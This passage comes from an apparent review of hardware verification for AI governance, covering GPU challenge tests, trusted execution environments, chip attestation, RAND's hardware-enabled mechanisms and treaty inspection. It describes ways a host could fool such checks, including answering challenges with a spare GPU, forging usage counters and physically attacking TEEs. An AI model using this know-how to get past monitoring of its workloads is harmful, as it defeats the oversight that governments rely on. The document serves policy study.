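This evidence is experimental, unlike most of the evidence for the other proposals, but it comes from a laboratory study of individual GPUs. Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss a cheat or accuse an honest host. The test can identify the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so a host could keep a spare H100 to answer for one that was busy with something else. Inspectors could prevent this by challenging every GPU at the same moment with different data.

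The random data also takes up memory that the GPU needs for legitimate work. Gloria Z suggests a challenge based on the weights of the declared model, which should be in memory anyway. This would show that the approved model was loaded but not that requests passed through the filter before reaching it.

### Whether governments should rely on TEEs

Researchers disagree about how far governments should rely on TEEs, partly because they have different settings in mind. Gloria Z, who is among the more hopeful, thinks side channels, firmware flaws and even physical attacks are serious but don't make the approach unworkable, and that the largest obstacle is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. But Gloria Z doubts that companies selling private AI services would pay to secure their products against a government.

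Gomes (2026) goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposing chip-level attestation and TEEs as part of an alternative to restricting models that anyone can download. The developer of a public model has no secret key to withhold, so the chips themselves would have to limit any large job that hasn't passed attestation. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without this feature would remain in use.

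Ansari's two taxonomies of governance methods give attestation different ratings. In April, Ansari rated workload attestation on AI chips as needing research before governments could depend on it. In September, Ansari rated the attestation of AI models in use as "near-term" (about two to three years away), because the technology exists but AI companies mostly haven't offered it to customers. The September rating describes availability. Ansari judges resistance to attack separately, and found no method adequate against a powerful state running its own AI systems.

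One reason for the April rating is out of date. Ansari wrote that confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs, but NVIDIA's Blackwell generation protects the links among up to eight GPUs. DDRop has since strengthened the other reason, that a determined owner can attack the hardware.

RAND, an American research organization, has studied features built into chips to support rules about their use, which it calls hardware-enabled mechanisms. According to Ansari, its proposals include a license without which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal speed, and a limit on which chips can exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses limiting how many AI chips can work together. Such a limit would make it harder to train a model on 100 hidden GPUs, even if inspectors never found them, but training methods that need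 less communication are making it less effective. RAND warned in its report that the H100's existing features don't protect the GPU from physical attack, and that hardware-enabled mechanisms need more research before anyone can trust them in an adversary's possession.

Monfared and colleagues reject the vendor's hardware as the basis for oversight. They argue that NVIDIA's firmware is closed, that a host with enough privileges can reset or forge the GPU's usage counters, and that researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. The record of attacks supports them. But their tests measure how busy a GPU is and what is in its memory, and neither measurement shows whether a safety filter checked a request. For a rule that requires this check, their methods could supplement attestation but not replace it.

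None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen.

Even with better tools, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, because closer inspection also exposes more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, and both numbers were political judgments about acceptable risk. They never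 agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.
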